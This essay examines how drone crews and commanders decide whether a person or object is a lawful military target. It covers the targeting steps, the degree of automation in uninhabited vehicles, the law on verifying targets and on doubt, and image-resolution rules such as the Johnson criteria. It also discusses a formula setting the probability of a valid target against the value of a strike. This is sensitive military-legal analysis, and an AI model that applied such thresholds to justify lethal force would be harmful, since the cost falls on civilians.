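# Human judgement and lethal force: telling valid military targets from invalid ones, and what context means to an operator

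## Operators, uninhabited vehicles and the decision to strike

An uninhabited vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, ship or submarine with no person aboard. A remote operator or the vehicle's own software controls it, and many vehicles combine the two. Military writers also call these vehicles unmanned or uncrewed. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, preferred "uninhabited" because women as well as men serve in the armed forces, though they thought the word slightly misleading because an operator is always involved somewhere. Their chapters open and close a study by a seven-country NATO task group, which described the vehicles' usual work as dull, dirty and dangerous, mostly long hours of surveillance with a growing share of combat.

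Once the vehicle carries a weapon, someone has to decide whether the law of armed conflict and the orders in force allow an attack on what the sensors show. A valid target is a person or object that both allow to be attacked. The law permits attacks only on combatants, on civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and on military objectives. It also obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target first. A truck that is a valid target while it carries shells may no longer be one when it carries flour the next day.

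### Who sits where

The operator is the person who controls the vehicle or its weapon, working from a control station that may be a few kilometres behind the front or on another continent. On larger armed aircraft, two people usually share the job. A pilot flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator aims the cameras and keeps them on whatever the crew is watching. Intelligence analysts, often in a different building, compare the video with other material such as intercepted signals, earlier imagery and reports from the ground.

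The commander authorises the attack, or sets the terms on which someone else may authorise it. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes the British version of those terms. A Targeting and Effects Directive defines who or what counts as a target and who may take which decision, and rules of engagement set out when forces may use their weapons. Where an attack puts civilians at risk, someone with the authority to accept that risk must do so. Ministers and senior officials take the most sensitive decisions themselves. A legal adviser (a judge advocate in American forces) interprets the law and the rules of engagement for the commander, who makes the decision.

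Who in this group has the authority to fire depends on the target. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021), the operator normally has it when the target already appears in the air tasking order, the daily document that assigns aircraft to missions. When a target turns up unexpectedly, commanders should delegate the authority to whichever control centre has the best information, and the operator may have to wait for its clearance. Certain sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander.

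### One strike in order

Militaries distinguish between deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting is used for targets that planners have identified and located in advance, often by days or weeks. Dynamic targeting is used for targets that appear too late to be included in the plan. Both require substantially the same judgements, but dynamic targeting leaves far less time for them, and the operator's own judgement matters more. The Air Force divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

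Suppose an armed aircraft is watching a farming district where the enemy has been moving rocket launchers. At dusk, its camera picks up a lorry parked behind a barn.

**Find.** The crew or an analyst detects the lorry and notices that it resembles something on the commander's list of priorities. At this stage it is only a possible target. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders to specify the object their sensors should search for, so commanders decide what counts as interesting before the first image arrives.

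**Fix.** The crew turns more sensors on the lorry to establish what it is and exactly where it is. This is the first step at which somebody must judge whether it is a valid target. American doctrine identifies an object in levels, establishing first whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, where possible, what the people controlling it intend to do. For the lorry, this means asking whose it is, whether the long shape under the tarpaulin is a launcher or a stack of irrigation pipe, and whether anyone is preparing to fire. Positive identification, the military standard of reasonable certainty that an observed entity is a valid military objective, belongs to this step, though later steps return to it.

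**Track.** The crew keeps the sensors on the lorry as it drives off. If it passes under trees and they lose sight of it, they may have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well, because a lorry that comes out on the far side may be a different one. The crew must judge whether it is the same lorry, and if they are wrong, they will apply a correct identification to the wrong vehicle.

**Target.** Staff at the operations centre check the proposed attack against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list of protected places. They estimate the harm to civilians and nearby property, choose an aircraft and a weapon, and obtain approval. The central part of this work, which the Air Force calls target validation, includes checking whether attacking the target would still contribute to the commander's objectives. This can be the longest step because it has so many requirements.

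In the engage step, somebody confirms once more that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the operator, who must receive and understand it. NATO asks for a similar check on targets that have already passed through the whole deliberate targeting process. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the people carrying out the attack must still establish that the object in front of them is the one their headquarters approved.

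In the assess stage, analysts use sensors to examine the result and judge whether the attack had its intended effect. They may recommend another strike, which reopens the question of whether the target is valid, since the first weapon may have changed both the object and the people around it.

Somebody has to judge the target when fixing it, when holding the track, when approving the attack and just before firing. In the textbook sequence, different people make some of these judgements, and each has a chance to catch an earlier error. An armed remotely piloted aircraft can shorten this sequence. The U.S. Air Force notes that when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, the find and fix steps may happen almost together, and the target and engage steps may follow without lengthy coordination and approval. The crew can then act faster, but with less independent checking.

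The same doctrine also distinguishes a target's physical characteristics from its functional ones, which helps to explain why the fix is hard. Physical characteristics describe what the target is, and a person or a sensor can observe them. Functional characteristics describe what it does and how much it matters to the enemy. Analysts usually cannot observe these directly, and according to the doctrine they may need speculation as well as a good deal of inference to reach a plausible conclusion. The lorry's tarpaulin and axles are physical characteristics, but whether it is supplying a rocket battery is a functional one, and the picture may contain no evidence either way.

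A faster pace of strikes makes all of this harder. Tollast and colleagues cite reports that the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, or about 75 an hour. Counter-terrorism campaigns, by their account, might produce one planned operation every few weeks and a handful of dynamic ones a day. They attribute the scale of the Iran strikes to decades of accumulated data. Much of the judging must therefore have been done long before launch, and a judgement made early can go out of date.

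According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), a revision of the American doctrine on 1 May 2026 added a definition of "target custody" and requirements for mitigating and responding to civilian harm. It also reinforced the point that dynamic targeting is a process and not a type of mission.

### How much the operator does by hand

In manual control, or teleoperation, the operator steers the vehicle directly and initiates each change in its behaviour. This works poorly over long distances because signals may arrive too late for the operator to correct the vehicle's movements.

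Supervisory control leaves those fast corrections to the machine. The operator watches the automated functions, makes sure the right one starts at the right moment, and steps in when something goes wrong. Draper and colleagues list several weaknesses of this arrangement. A narrow data link or poor sensor coverage leaves the operator with a "keyhole perspective" on the scene. If the link fails, the operator cannot notice or react to unexpected events. Supervising may also take more mental effort than steering did.

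In 2006, cooperative control was mostly a proposal. The machine would take on some of the supervision, based on the overall task, and would work closely with the operator. Their abilities would overlap so that either could do certain tasks, and the division of labour would change with the situation.

Draper and colleagues describe a scale of levels that runs from no decision-making authority for the machine to all of it. If the machine handles flight control but only the operator can consent to using a weapon, the vehicle sits near the top of the scale for flying and at the bottom for firing, so a single number would describe it badly.

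According to the 2006 chapters, some researchers count four or five levels of automation and others as many as ten, and they apply these levels separately to acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Draper and colleagues also describe a British-style "contract" approach, Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, in which the operator delegates particular tasks to the computer within agreed limits. Under such a contract, responsibility for a task can pass to the computer, but in their view people keep authority and remain accountable for having delegated it.

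One of their examples shows when this division is hard to maintain. An aircraft needs enough autonomy to complete its mission when jamming or sunspots disrupt communications, but its rules of engagement allow force only if the human operator authorises it. An aircraft that loses contact may therefore keep flying but may not fire. This gives a military that expects heavy jamming a reason to want the machine to make the decision to fire as well.

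### Three kinds of system

Public argument about "drones" and "military AI" often runs together three things that place the choice of target differently.

With a remotely operated weapon, a person at a distance chooses what to attack. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) gives the remotely piloted aircraft as its current example of remote operation, and air forces also fly armed versions. The aircraft may automatically hold itself steady, follow a route or keep a camera on a moving object, but it does not select targets.

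A decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets but does not apply force. Tollast and colleagues report that the United States uses one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to host, manage and partly automate its targeting work. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that gave the system its name, uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in video and satellite images. By definition, at least one human decision comes between such software's output and an attack, but that decision may involve little judgement. Sari observes that automation sometimes reduces the operator's role to confirmation, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

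An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Sari's best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected warships against missiles and aircraft since 1980. During an engagement it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no input from its operator. He lists the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area in search of a target, as a similar system. Militaries have so far used such weapons mainly against objects that are military by nature, in places where civilians are mostly absent. Their record therefore gives little evidence of how a machine would handle the lorry behind the barn. Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and settings.

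Even here, the operator chooses the category of target by supplying a target profile, the stored set of sensed features that the weapon treats as marking a target. The software then searches for a match and selects the individual target. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automated, and he proposes that the states now discussing these weapons at the United Nations define them by how operator and system divide the work.

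A vehicle can also change category during a mission. Annett and colleagues cite remotely piloted aircraft that navigate automatically in transit and autonomous boats that receive new tasks by remote link. They want military documents to specify what each subsystem does instead of applying one word to the whole platform. They worry that a commander who believes a vehicle is remotely operated, when its software can select targets, will underestimate the chance that it attacks on its own.

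### Discrimination, context and meaning

Draper and colleagues concluded that a human must make the ultimate decision to engage. Modern irregular fighters mix with civilians, avoid recognisable military vehicles and practise deception, which makes it very difficult for an autonomous machine to tell civilians from military targets. Experienced people can weigh the immediate and the broader context and may see through a new trick. They added that computers cannot comprehend the meaning of information "in human cognitive terms", by which they meant, for example, applying knowledge, appreciating implications and judging consequences.

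That reasoning dates from 2006, before the machine-learning systems that militaries now use, and it combines three claims that need to be assessed separately. The first concerns discrimination, the practical ability to tell valid targets from invalid ones. Human crews also make errors, so the difficulty of the task does not settle who should perform it without a standard for how much discrimination is enough. The second concerns context, meaning what facts about place, time, behaviour and purpose add to a sensor image, and how often they reverse the answer that the image alone would suggest. The third is that machines cannot grasp either of these, which Draper and colleagues treated as a fundamental limit of computers without reporting a test of it. A machine might also classify lorries correctly without understanding anything about them, so measuring its accuracy would not show whether it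 understands what it classifies.

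## What the law requires an operator to verify, and how sure the operator must be

The law of armed conflict sets a minimum standard for discrimination, which applies equally to remote crews. Schmitt (2012), in *Unmanned Combat Aircraft Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, found very few legal issues peculiar to armed drones. Critics had objected that drone crews do not see their targets with the naked eye, but this is also true of pilots who launch missiles from beyond visual range.

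Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but generally accepts the relevant provisions as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and regard it as binding. The rules define which people and objects forces may attack and require forces to check before attacking. They set no numerical threshold for how sure an attacker must be, and governments, courts and scholars have filled that gap in different ways.

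### Who and what forces may attack

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives, a term that lawyers often extend to people as well as things. In practice, the operator must sort whatever the camera shows into one of a few categories.

Combatants, the members of a state's armed forces, are valid targets because of their membership, even when they are asleep or driving a supply truck. Medical and religious personnel are exceptions. So is anyone who is out of the fight because he has been captured, clearly shows an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself. Those out of the fight keep their protection as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A soldier can therefore stop being a valid target within seconds, while the operator is watching.

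Civilians are people who belong to neither the armed forces nor an organised armed group. Forces may attack them only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who helps to fire a rocket is a valid target while he does so and regains full protection after he has gone back to his fields, though lawyers still argue about exactly when he regains it.

An object must pass two tests to count as a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that people forget the second test. Their example is a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross, but whose loss might not hamper the enemy at all.

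Hospitals, ambulances and cultural property have special protection in addition to the general rule. In a few cases, special protection still applies even when the object helps the enemy's war effort. For example, the Protocol forbids an attack on a dam or nuclear power station, even one that has become a military objective, if the attack might release water or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians.

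### Fighters without uniforms

Schmitt and Schauss observe that armed groups facing a stronger army have learned to make themselves harder to target by not distinguishing themselves from civilians. The operator then has to infer membership from behaviour. Schmitt and Schauss describe a man carrying a weapon towards an insurgent base camp, who may belong to the group or may be armed to protect himself in a lawless area. Similarly, a man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or mending a drain.

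Governments disagree about what membership means, so better information would not settle every such case. Schmitt and Schauss, with many states and commentators, hold that any member of an organised armed group may be attacked. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) limits this to members who have a "continuous combat function" and treats the rest as civilians. The man who keeps the group's accounts is a valid target on his way home under the first view but not under the second. Two operators could agree on every fact about him and still reach opposite answers, each correct under the law as their own government reads it. Anyone measuring how well operators tell valid targets from invalid ones has to choose one of these readings before counting errors.

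### Verifying this target and not its category

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol puts distinction into practice by requiring those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects, have no special protection, and are military, and that no other provision prohibits the attack. Sari thinks this order is illogical because the law defines civilians by exclusion, as people who are not combatants. He would have the attacker first ask whether the person or object qualifies as a target, counting civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and then whether another provision still forbids the attack.

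An operator must verify the particular person or object that the weapon will hit. Sari gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher. Launchers as a class are military objectives by nature, but knowing this does not help an operator tell whether the object on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. Nor can an operator verify a house by establishing that it stands in a hostile area, and international judges have reasoned in the same way. In the *Strugar* case of 2005, the trial judges did not accept a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the Old Town of Dubrovnik as an excuse for shelling it. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In 2009, the appeal judges in the case of Dragomir Milošević refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the zones in which they took place.

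Sari divides verification into four steps. The lorry behind the barn, with a long shape under its tarpaulin, shows what each of them demands.

The crew and its analysts first gather the facts they need about the lorry and the wider situation, such as whether the enemy still has launchers in the district. In its 1973 commentary on the draft treaty, the ICRC treated a complete lack of information about a military objective's existence or whereabouts as a bar to attack.

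They then assess how reliable the information is. Sari treats this as a separate step from collecting it, because verifying something means testing its accuracy, and because the treaty's rules on doubt make sense only if the attacker has judged how far to trust the information. Denmark tells its forces to rely on several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. If an informant's report of a launcher and an intercepted call both come from the same rumour, the crew may believe it has two pieces of evidence when it has only one.

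An American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, may have gone wrong at this stage. It killed almost 170 people, most of them children, in the first hours of the 2026 war. Unnamed defence officials quoted in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* said that Iran's military had once occupied the building, and that the American government had intelligence of its conversion into a school, but that this intelligence never reached the strike's planners. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and the officials' account is unconfirmed. If they are right, the planners' information was out of date, and nobody had checked whether it was still correct.

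The third step is legal characterisation, which means fitting the facts to the legal definitions. It is the only one of the four steps that Article 57 states expressly. The lorry is a military objective if the shape under the tarpaulin is a launcher, but a civilian object if the shape is irrigation pipe, however suspiciously the driver behaves.

The last step is individuation, confirming that the entity about to be struck is the one all the earlier work was about. Norway, for example, requires its forces to identify a person again if they have lost sight of him. Headquarters cannot complete this step in advance, because its staff work from a target folder, a file of intelligence about the lorry that may be days or weeks old when the weapon is ready. Sari concludes that no single stage of the targeting process fulfils the duty to verify, and that the duty continues until the attack begins.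 The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere.

In NATO practice, positive identification completes the fourth step, but it can hide the fact that the third is incomplete. Sari cites researcher Merel Ekelhof's observation that a crew may formally achieve positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not show the object is a lawful target.

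States have disagreed since the treaty was drafted about how much of this falls to the operator. Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out Article 57's precautions. Most states now reject that view. Britain extends the responsibility to anyone with discretion in how to carry out an attack, from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Schmitt wrote in 2012 that American drone crews in Afghanistan had the technical means to attack on their own but not the authority, which belonged to designated senior officers in operations centres or, in some defensive situations, to commanders on the ground. The crews still had legal duties of their own. A separate clause of Article 57 requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, and the sensor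 operator is often the first person able to notice.

### What "feasible" demands

The ICRC's draft offered states two versions of the duty. One required attackers to "ensure" that they had duly identified their objectives as military, and the other required them to take all reasonable steps to ensure this. The British delegation objected that the first version imposed an unrealistic, absolute obligation. Belgium argued that precautions are an obligation of means rather than of result, a distinction it took from civil law. The conference settled on the word "feasible".

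The duty is therefore one of conduct, so a crew that did everything feasible to verify its target has not broken this rule even if it killed a civilian. Firing after a careless look breaks the rule even if the target turns out to be a launcher. The number of mistakes alone cannot show whether a force obeys the rule, although a high number is a reason to examine how it verifies targets.

States have generally defined feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances, humanitarian as well as military. An attacker may consider the danger to forces who would have to gather more information, other demands on surveillance aircraft, and the weapons at hand. An attacker with greater means must do more. A drone crew is in no personal danger while it watches, and Schmitt says a typical mission lasted 24 hours for the Predator, then the most widely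 used armed American drone. A crew with that much time has less justification for ending its checks early than a patrol under fire, unless the target is about to move or troops on the ground are in danger.

A strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 21 September 2015 shows how a force can collect information without verifying its target. Aircraft of the American-led coalition against the Islamic State (ISIL) destroyed two homes of the Razzo family and killed four people. The legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque examined the coalition's partly redacted report in Just Security, an online law journal. Intelligence had placed ISIL in a building next to the homes, and the latest intelligence report was from August. A drone then filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening and closing a gate for arriving vehicles, and no women or children. The coalition interpreted the men's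 activity at the gate as "access control". It did not find the absence of weapons unusual, because ISIL fighters conceal their weapons at headquarters and safe houses.

Haque objects that men open gates at family homes as well. Evidence that fits a civilian house as well as a military one does not change the probability that the house is military, no matter how much of it the crew records. If visible weapons would have confirmed the coalition's view that the homes were military, their absence should have counted at least slightly against that view. Haque reads Article 57 as requiring attackers to look for evidence that is inconsistent with the target being civilian. Nothing in the report suggested that longer surveillance was impossible or that any delay would have been harmful. Because of the redactions, he does not conclude that the strike was unlawful.

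Haque also noted that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015, omitted the duty to verify targets, although an American army manual had included a version of it in 1956. In July 2023, the Pentagon added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

### How much doubt is too much

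Some doubt usually remains after an operator has done everything feasible to verify a target. The main official standards differ in strictness and apply at different points in the process. The wording here follows Sari's quotations from the ICRC's 1987 commentary, the national manuals and NATO doctrine.

| Source | Standard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | "Slight doubt" | Even this much obliges planners to call for more information |
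| United Kingdom | "Substantial doubt" | Only this much gives a person the benefit of the doubt |
| Norway | More likely than not | Below this level, forces may not attack |
| France | "Reasonable certainty" | Forces must reach it when analysing the target and again before any engagement |
| Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Doubt calls for more information until forces reach it |
| NATO | "Reasonable certainty" | Positive identification must provide it just before the engagement |
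| United States | Honest and genuine good-faith belief | Mere speculation is not enough |

Many military lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic, since intelligence in war is rarely complete and there is almost always slight doubt about an enemy who hides among civilians. But the sentence they object to concerns when an attacker must keep seeking information, and that duty extends only as far as is feasible. The ICRC's later guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, from 2009, is explicitly flexible, tying the standard to the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.

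The British manual adds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or to preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss, who reproduce the text, infer that military factors help to decide whether a doubt is substantial. On that reading, a doubt that would stop an attack on a quiet day might not stop one when a patrol is pinned down.

Norway's manual comes closest to setting a numerical threshold, with its standard of "more likely than not". Taken literally, this would allow an attack on someone with a 49% chance of being a civilian. But under the same section, the doubt is also weighed against the consequences of not attacking, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts report in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). A probability above 50% may therefore be necessary but not always sufficient.

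Operators are most likely to meet the phrase "reasonable certainty", because it appears in rules of engagement. American forces adopted positive identification for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Schmitt and Schauss treat it as policy. They find the word "positive" misleading because it suggests a fixed level of certainty that the law does not contain. They also note that rules of engagement sometimes demand more than the law does, which means a crew can breach its orders and still act lawfully. In 2013, for example, the White House went beyond the law by requiring "near certainty" for counter-terrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

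Sources also disagree about how to classify some countries. Haque places France with Britain under "substantial doubt", and Spain with the Netherlands, which gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty until proven otherwise. The difference probably comes from the documents they use. France made a declaration on doubt when it ratified the Protocol in 2001, whereas Sari quotes the French military manual, and for Spain he uses a 2022 doctrine publication.

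The American standard depends more on the decision-maker's honesty than on the strength of the evidence. The manual does set some limits, and under it being a man of military age is not enough by itself to make someone a target. But a decision-maker can still believe something in good faith on weak evidence. The Mosul report, for example, found no bad faith in a decision based on footage of a gate.

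Courts have also asked for reasonable grounds. In 2019, the judges in the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing effectively to military action. They judged this from the attacker's position, using the information available at the time. Facts discovered after the attack therefore count neither for nor against the attacker. The word "could" also allows for disagreement, because two reasonable crews might draw opposite conclusions from the same footage. Israel's Supreme Court set a stricter standard in 2006. It required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" before an attack on a civilian said to be taking a direct part in hostilities, and it called the army's burden heavy.

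### The presumption of civilian status

The Protocol contains two rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50(1), anyone whose status remains doubtful "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. When in doubt, attackers must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

Nasu and Watts think the difference between "considered" and "presumed" matters. They argue that the drafters deliberately avoided a formal presumption about people because soldiers would find it unworkable in combat. Schmitt and Schauss read the same records and conclude that the drafters only wanted to avoid a clash with the separate presumption about prisoners of war, and that the choice of word does not change the meaning. Nasu and Watts also point out that Article 52(3) does not cover means of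 transport, so on their reading a rule of doubt protects the driver of the doubtful lorry but not the lorry itself. Schmitt and Schauss accept that the text has this limit, but think it self-evident that doubt can rule out attacks on other objects too. On either view, an operator who cannot strike the lorry without killing the driver has to resolve both doubts.

Until 2023, the Pentagon's manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, arguing that one would require unrealistic certainty and encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The July 2023 revision reversed this position and requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A footnote adds that courtroom rules of evidence do not apply to this presumption.

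Nasu and Watts think the new text goes too far. The Protocol's rules apply only in cases of doubt, whereas the manual seems to make civilian status the starting point for everything a soldier sees. They ask whether troops will hesitate, and whether the presumption impedes preparations such as aiming a weapon or measuring the range. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – What's In a Presumption?* raises a different objection. Telling jurors to presume a defendant innocent means little unless they are also told how much evidence overturns that presumption. The manual does not specify how much information overturns the presumption of civilian status, and instead refers the commander back to good faith.

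### Whether certainty should vary with the stakes

Sari thinks it is misguided to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger a mistake would create. Many writers accept some version of this view but disagree about how far the threshold may fall.

Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss summarise, borrows from American constitutional law on searches, in which police need stronger grounds for more intrusive measures. Attacking enemy soldiers or military equipment would require only the equivalent of reasonable suspicion. Attacking objects that normally serve civilians would require probable cause, and attacking civilians taking a direct part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the information. For irregular targets outside an area of active hostilities, he proposes something like clear and convincing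 proof. These tiers give an operator a usable starting point only after someone has decided which tier the target belongs to, which is often in doubt.

Schmitt and Schauss prefer a continuous scale. An attack becomes lawful, on their account, when

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.*

They break each probability into the events it depends on. The attack achieves its effect only if the attacker has identified the target correctly, the weapon kills or damages it, and the death or damage leads to the wider effect, such as disrupting the enemy's command. Unintended harm follows if the attacker has misidentified the target and the weapon hits it.

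Some rearrangement shows what this implies for a single person. The weapon is as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, so that factor cancels. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a valid target, *B* the value of the desired effect, reduced to allow for the chance that the death does not bring it about, and *H* the value attached to killing a civilian by mistake. The condition becomes *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or

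*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the benefit and the harm have equal weight, the operator must be more than 50% sure that the person is a fighter. If the harm weighs nine times as much as the benefit, the operator must be 90% sure. If the benefit weighs four times as much as the harm, 20% is enough, so the operator may fire at someone who is four times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter.

Schmitt and Schauss do not draw this last conclusion. They call their formula a framework for thought, warn against applying it mechanically, and accept that speculation can never justify an attack. But they write that an attack that disrupts enemy command at a valuable moment may be justified despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification".

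Haque (2012) had already argued against this kind of result in *Killing in the Fog of War*, on the grounds that balancing would permit soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. He holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to prevent a death, and that killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them as a side effect. He therefore argues that a soldier may not attack without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant. In his later work, this means that the evidence must clearly favour that conclusion and be reliable enough to support any belief at all, so a 20 per cent probability would not suffice, whatever the target's value.

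Haque also lets the required certainty vary above the minimum. In one of his examples, a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. Reasonable confidence is enough if they seem about to attack a comparable number of soldiers or civilians, and reasonable belief, the minimum, if they seem about to attack a substantially greater number. Most targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat would need conclusive reason.

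Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque imports ideas from outside the law. They think balancing fits existing law better, because states and the ICRC already treat doubt according to circumstances. Their main support is an analogy with proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They reason that if a valuable target can justify more incidental harm, it can also justify a greater risk of a mistake.

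The analogy with proportionality is partly circular. Sari notes that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks directed against military objectives, so verification has to come first. A commander who accepts that a bystander may die is attacking something he has good reason to think is military, whereas one who fires at a person with a 20% chance of being a fighter is aiming at someone who is probably a civilian. The law forbids making civilians the object of attack, however great the military advantage. Haque's minimum level of certainty therefore fits the structure of the rules better than a balancing test with no minimum. On most natural readings, Norway's and Britain's standards would also rule out the 20% case.

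However, suppose that a lorry is heading for a crowded checkpoint and the crew thinks there is a 40% chance that the driver is a suicide bomber. A firm minimum level of certainty would forbid the shot, even if holding fire would probably lead to more deaths. Haque accepts this because he sees a moral difference between killing and letting die, but a soldier at the checkpoint may not, and no treaty explicitly adopts his view. Britain and France made reservations about protecting their own troops, which suggests that some states want the law to allow for such cases.

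The choice between the two approaches matters less when the crew can wait. Haque would also require soldiers to accept as much risk as it takes to reach the necessary certainty, or else hold their fire. For the crew of an uninhabited aircraft, reaching it often means watching for another hour, and under either approach the crew should do so if the target is not about to act or escape. When time runs out, both approaches depend on a judgement of *p*. Schmitt and Schauss concede that nobody can calculate such quantities precisely, and they rely on a competent commander's sense of them. How far to trust that sense depends on how often crews with similar footage have been right.

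## How well a target must be told apart from what resembles it

To identify a target correctly, a crew needs both a picture with enough detail and the skill to interpret it, such as being able to tell a launcher from a load of pipe. Engineers have been measuring how much detail a picture needs since the 1950s. Psychologists have a standard way of measuring how well people tell one kind of thing from another. With both measures, a military can calculate and test "minimum discrimination", the least ability to tell valid targets from invalid ones that would justify an attack.

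### How much detail the picture needs

*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) traces the usual rule of thumb to John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the American army. In 1958 he compared military targets with patterns of alternating dark and light bars. A dark bar and the light bar next to it make one cycle. The more cycles a sensor could resolve across a target, the more often observers could say what it was. Engineers usually count the cycles across the target's smallest dimension, which for a vehicle is normally its height.

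The Johnson criteria give the number of cycles at which a group of observers succeeds half the time.

| Level | What the observer can say | Cycles for 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 |
| Orientation | Which way it is facing | 1.4 ± 0.35 |
| Recognition | What class it belongs to, such as jeep or tank | 4.0 ± 0.8 |
| Identification | Which member of the class it is, such as a particular model of tank | 6.4 ± 1.5 |

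A digital camera needs at least two rows of pixels to show one cycle. An observer will detect a lorry three metres tall half the time when each pixel covers 1.5 metres of its height, and will identify the model half the time when each pixel covers about 23 centimetres.

Success half the time is a midpoint for comparing sensors, and far too low a standard for opening fire. In 1974, Lawson and Johnson added an equation for other success rates. In the form that Sjaardema and colleagues print, *r* is the number of cycles the sensor resolves divided by the number in the table, and the chance of success with unlimited time is

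*P* = *r*^*E* / (1 + *r*^*E*), where *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*r*.

A sensor that resolves four cycles lets observers recognise a lorry as a lorry half the time, but by this equation they will identify the model only about 19% of the time. Doubling the cycles given in the table raises the success rate from 50% to about 94%. The crew can double the cycles by halving the distance or the field of view. All these rates fall when observers have little time to look. An observer who searches only for the average time needed to find a target reaches about 63% of the unlimited-time rate.

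Johnson meant his numbers as a rough guide for his own branch, and later experiments showed that they leave out a lot. In a 1975 study that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, observers' success with the same type of aircraft changed markedly with the viewing angle. In another, from 1970, observers did better with vehicles against foliage than against sand. A third found that identifying an F-100 fighter depended on seeing its engine intakes and the position of its fuselage. If a tarpaulin hides the one part that distinguishes a launcher, sharper pictures of the rest of the lorry may not help. Individual scores in a 1969 test with letters and numbers ranged from 50% to 97%, and Sjaardema and colleagues complain that the prediction models still rarely allow for such differences between people.

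The criteria also depend only on the finest pattern a sensor can resolve, not on how well it shows coarser detail. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, called them "fundamentally flawed" for this reason and proposed the targeting task performance metric instead, which they found more accurate. Both measures predict whether an observer can name the type of object in the picture.

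### Why the type does not settle the status

Identifying an aircraft's type is sometimes enough to tell friend from enemy. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Trsek (2014), in *Cutting the Cord*, recounts that the pilots saw the helicopters but mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq flew. Since the two sides flew different helicopters, the pilots would have known these were friendly if they had recognised them as Black Hawks.

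Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, warn that friendly, neutral and enemy forces increasingly use similar or even identical equipment. Their paper follows a British model in which "classification" means assigning an object to a general class and "identification" means deciding whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. An analyst who reports that a tank "has been identified" might mean either that she knows its model or that she knows whose it is. Sanders and Currin (1991), in *Human recognition of infrared images II*, asked observers to identify modern armoured vehicles and, as a separate task, to sort them into friend and foe.

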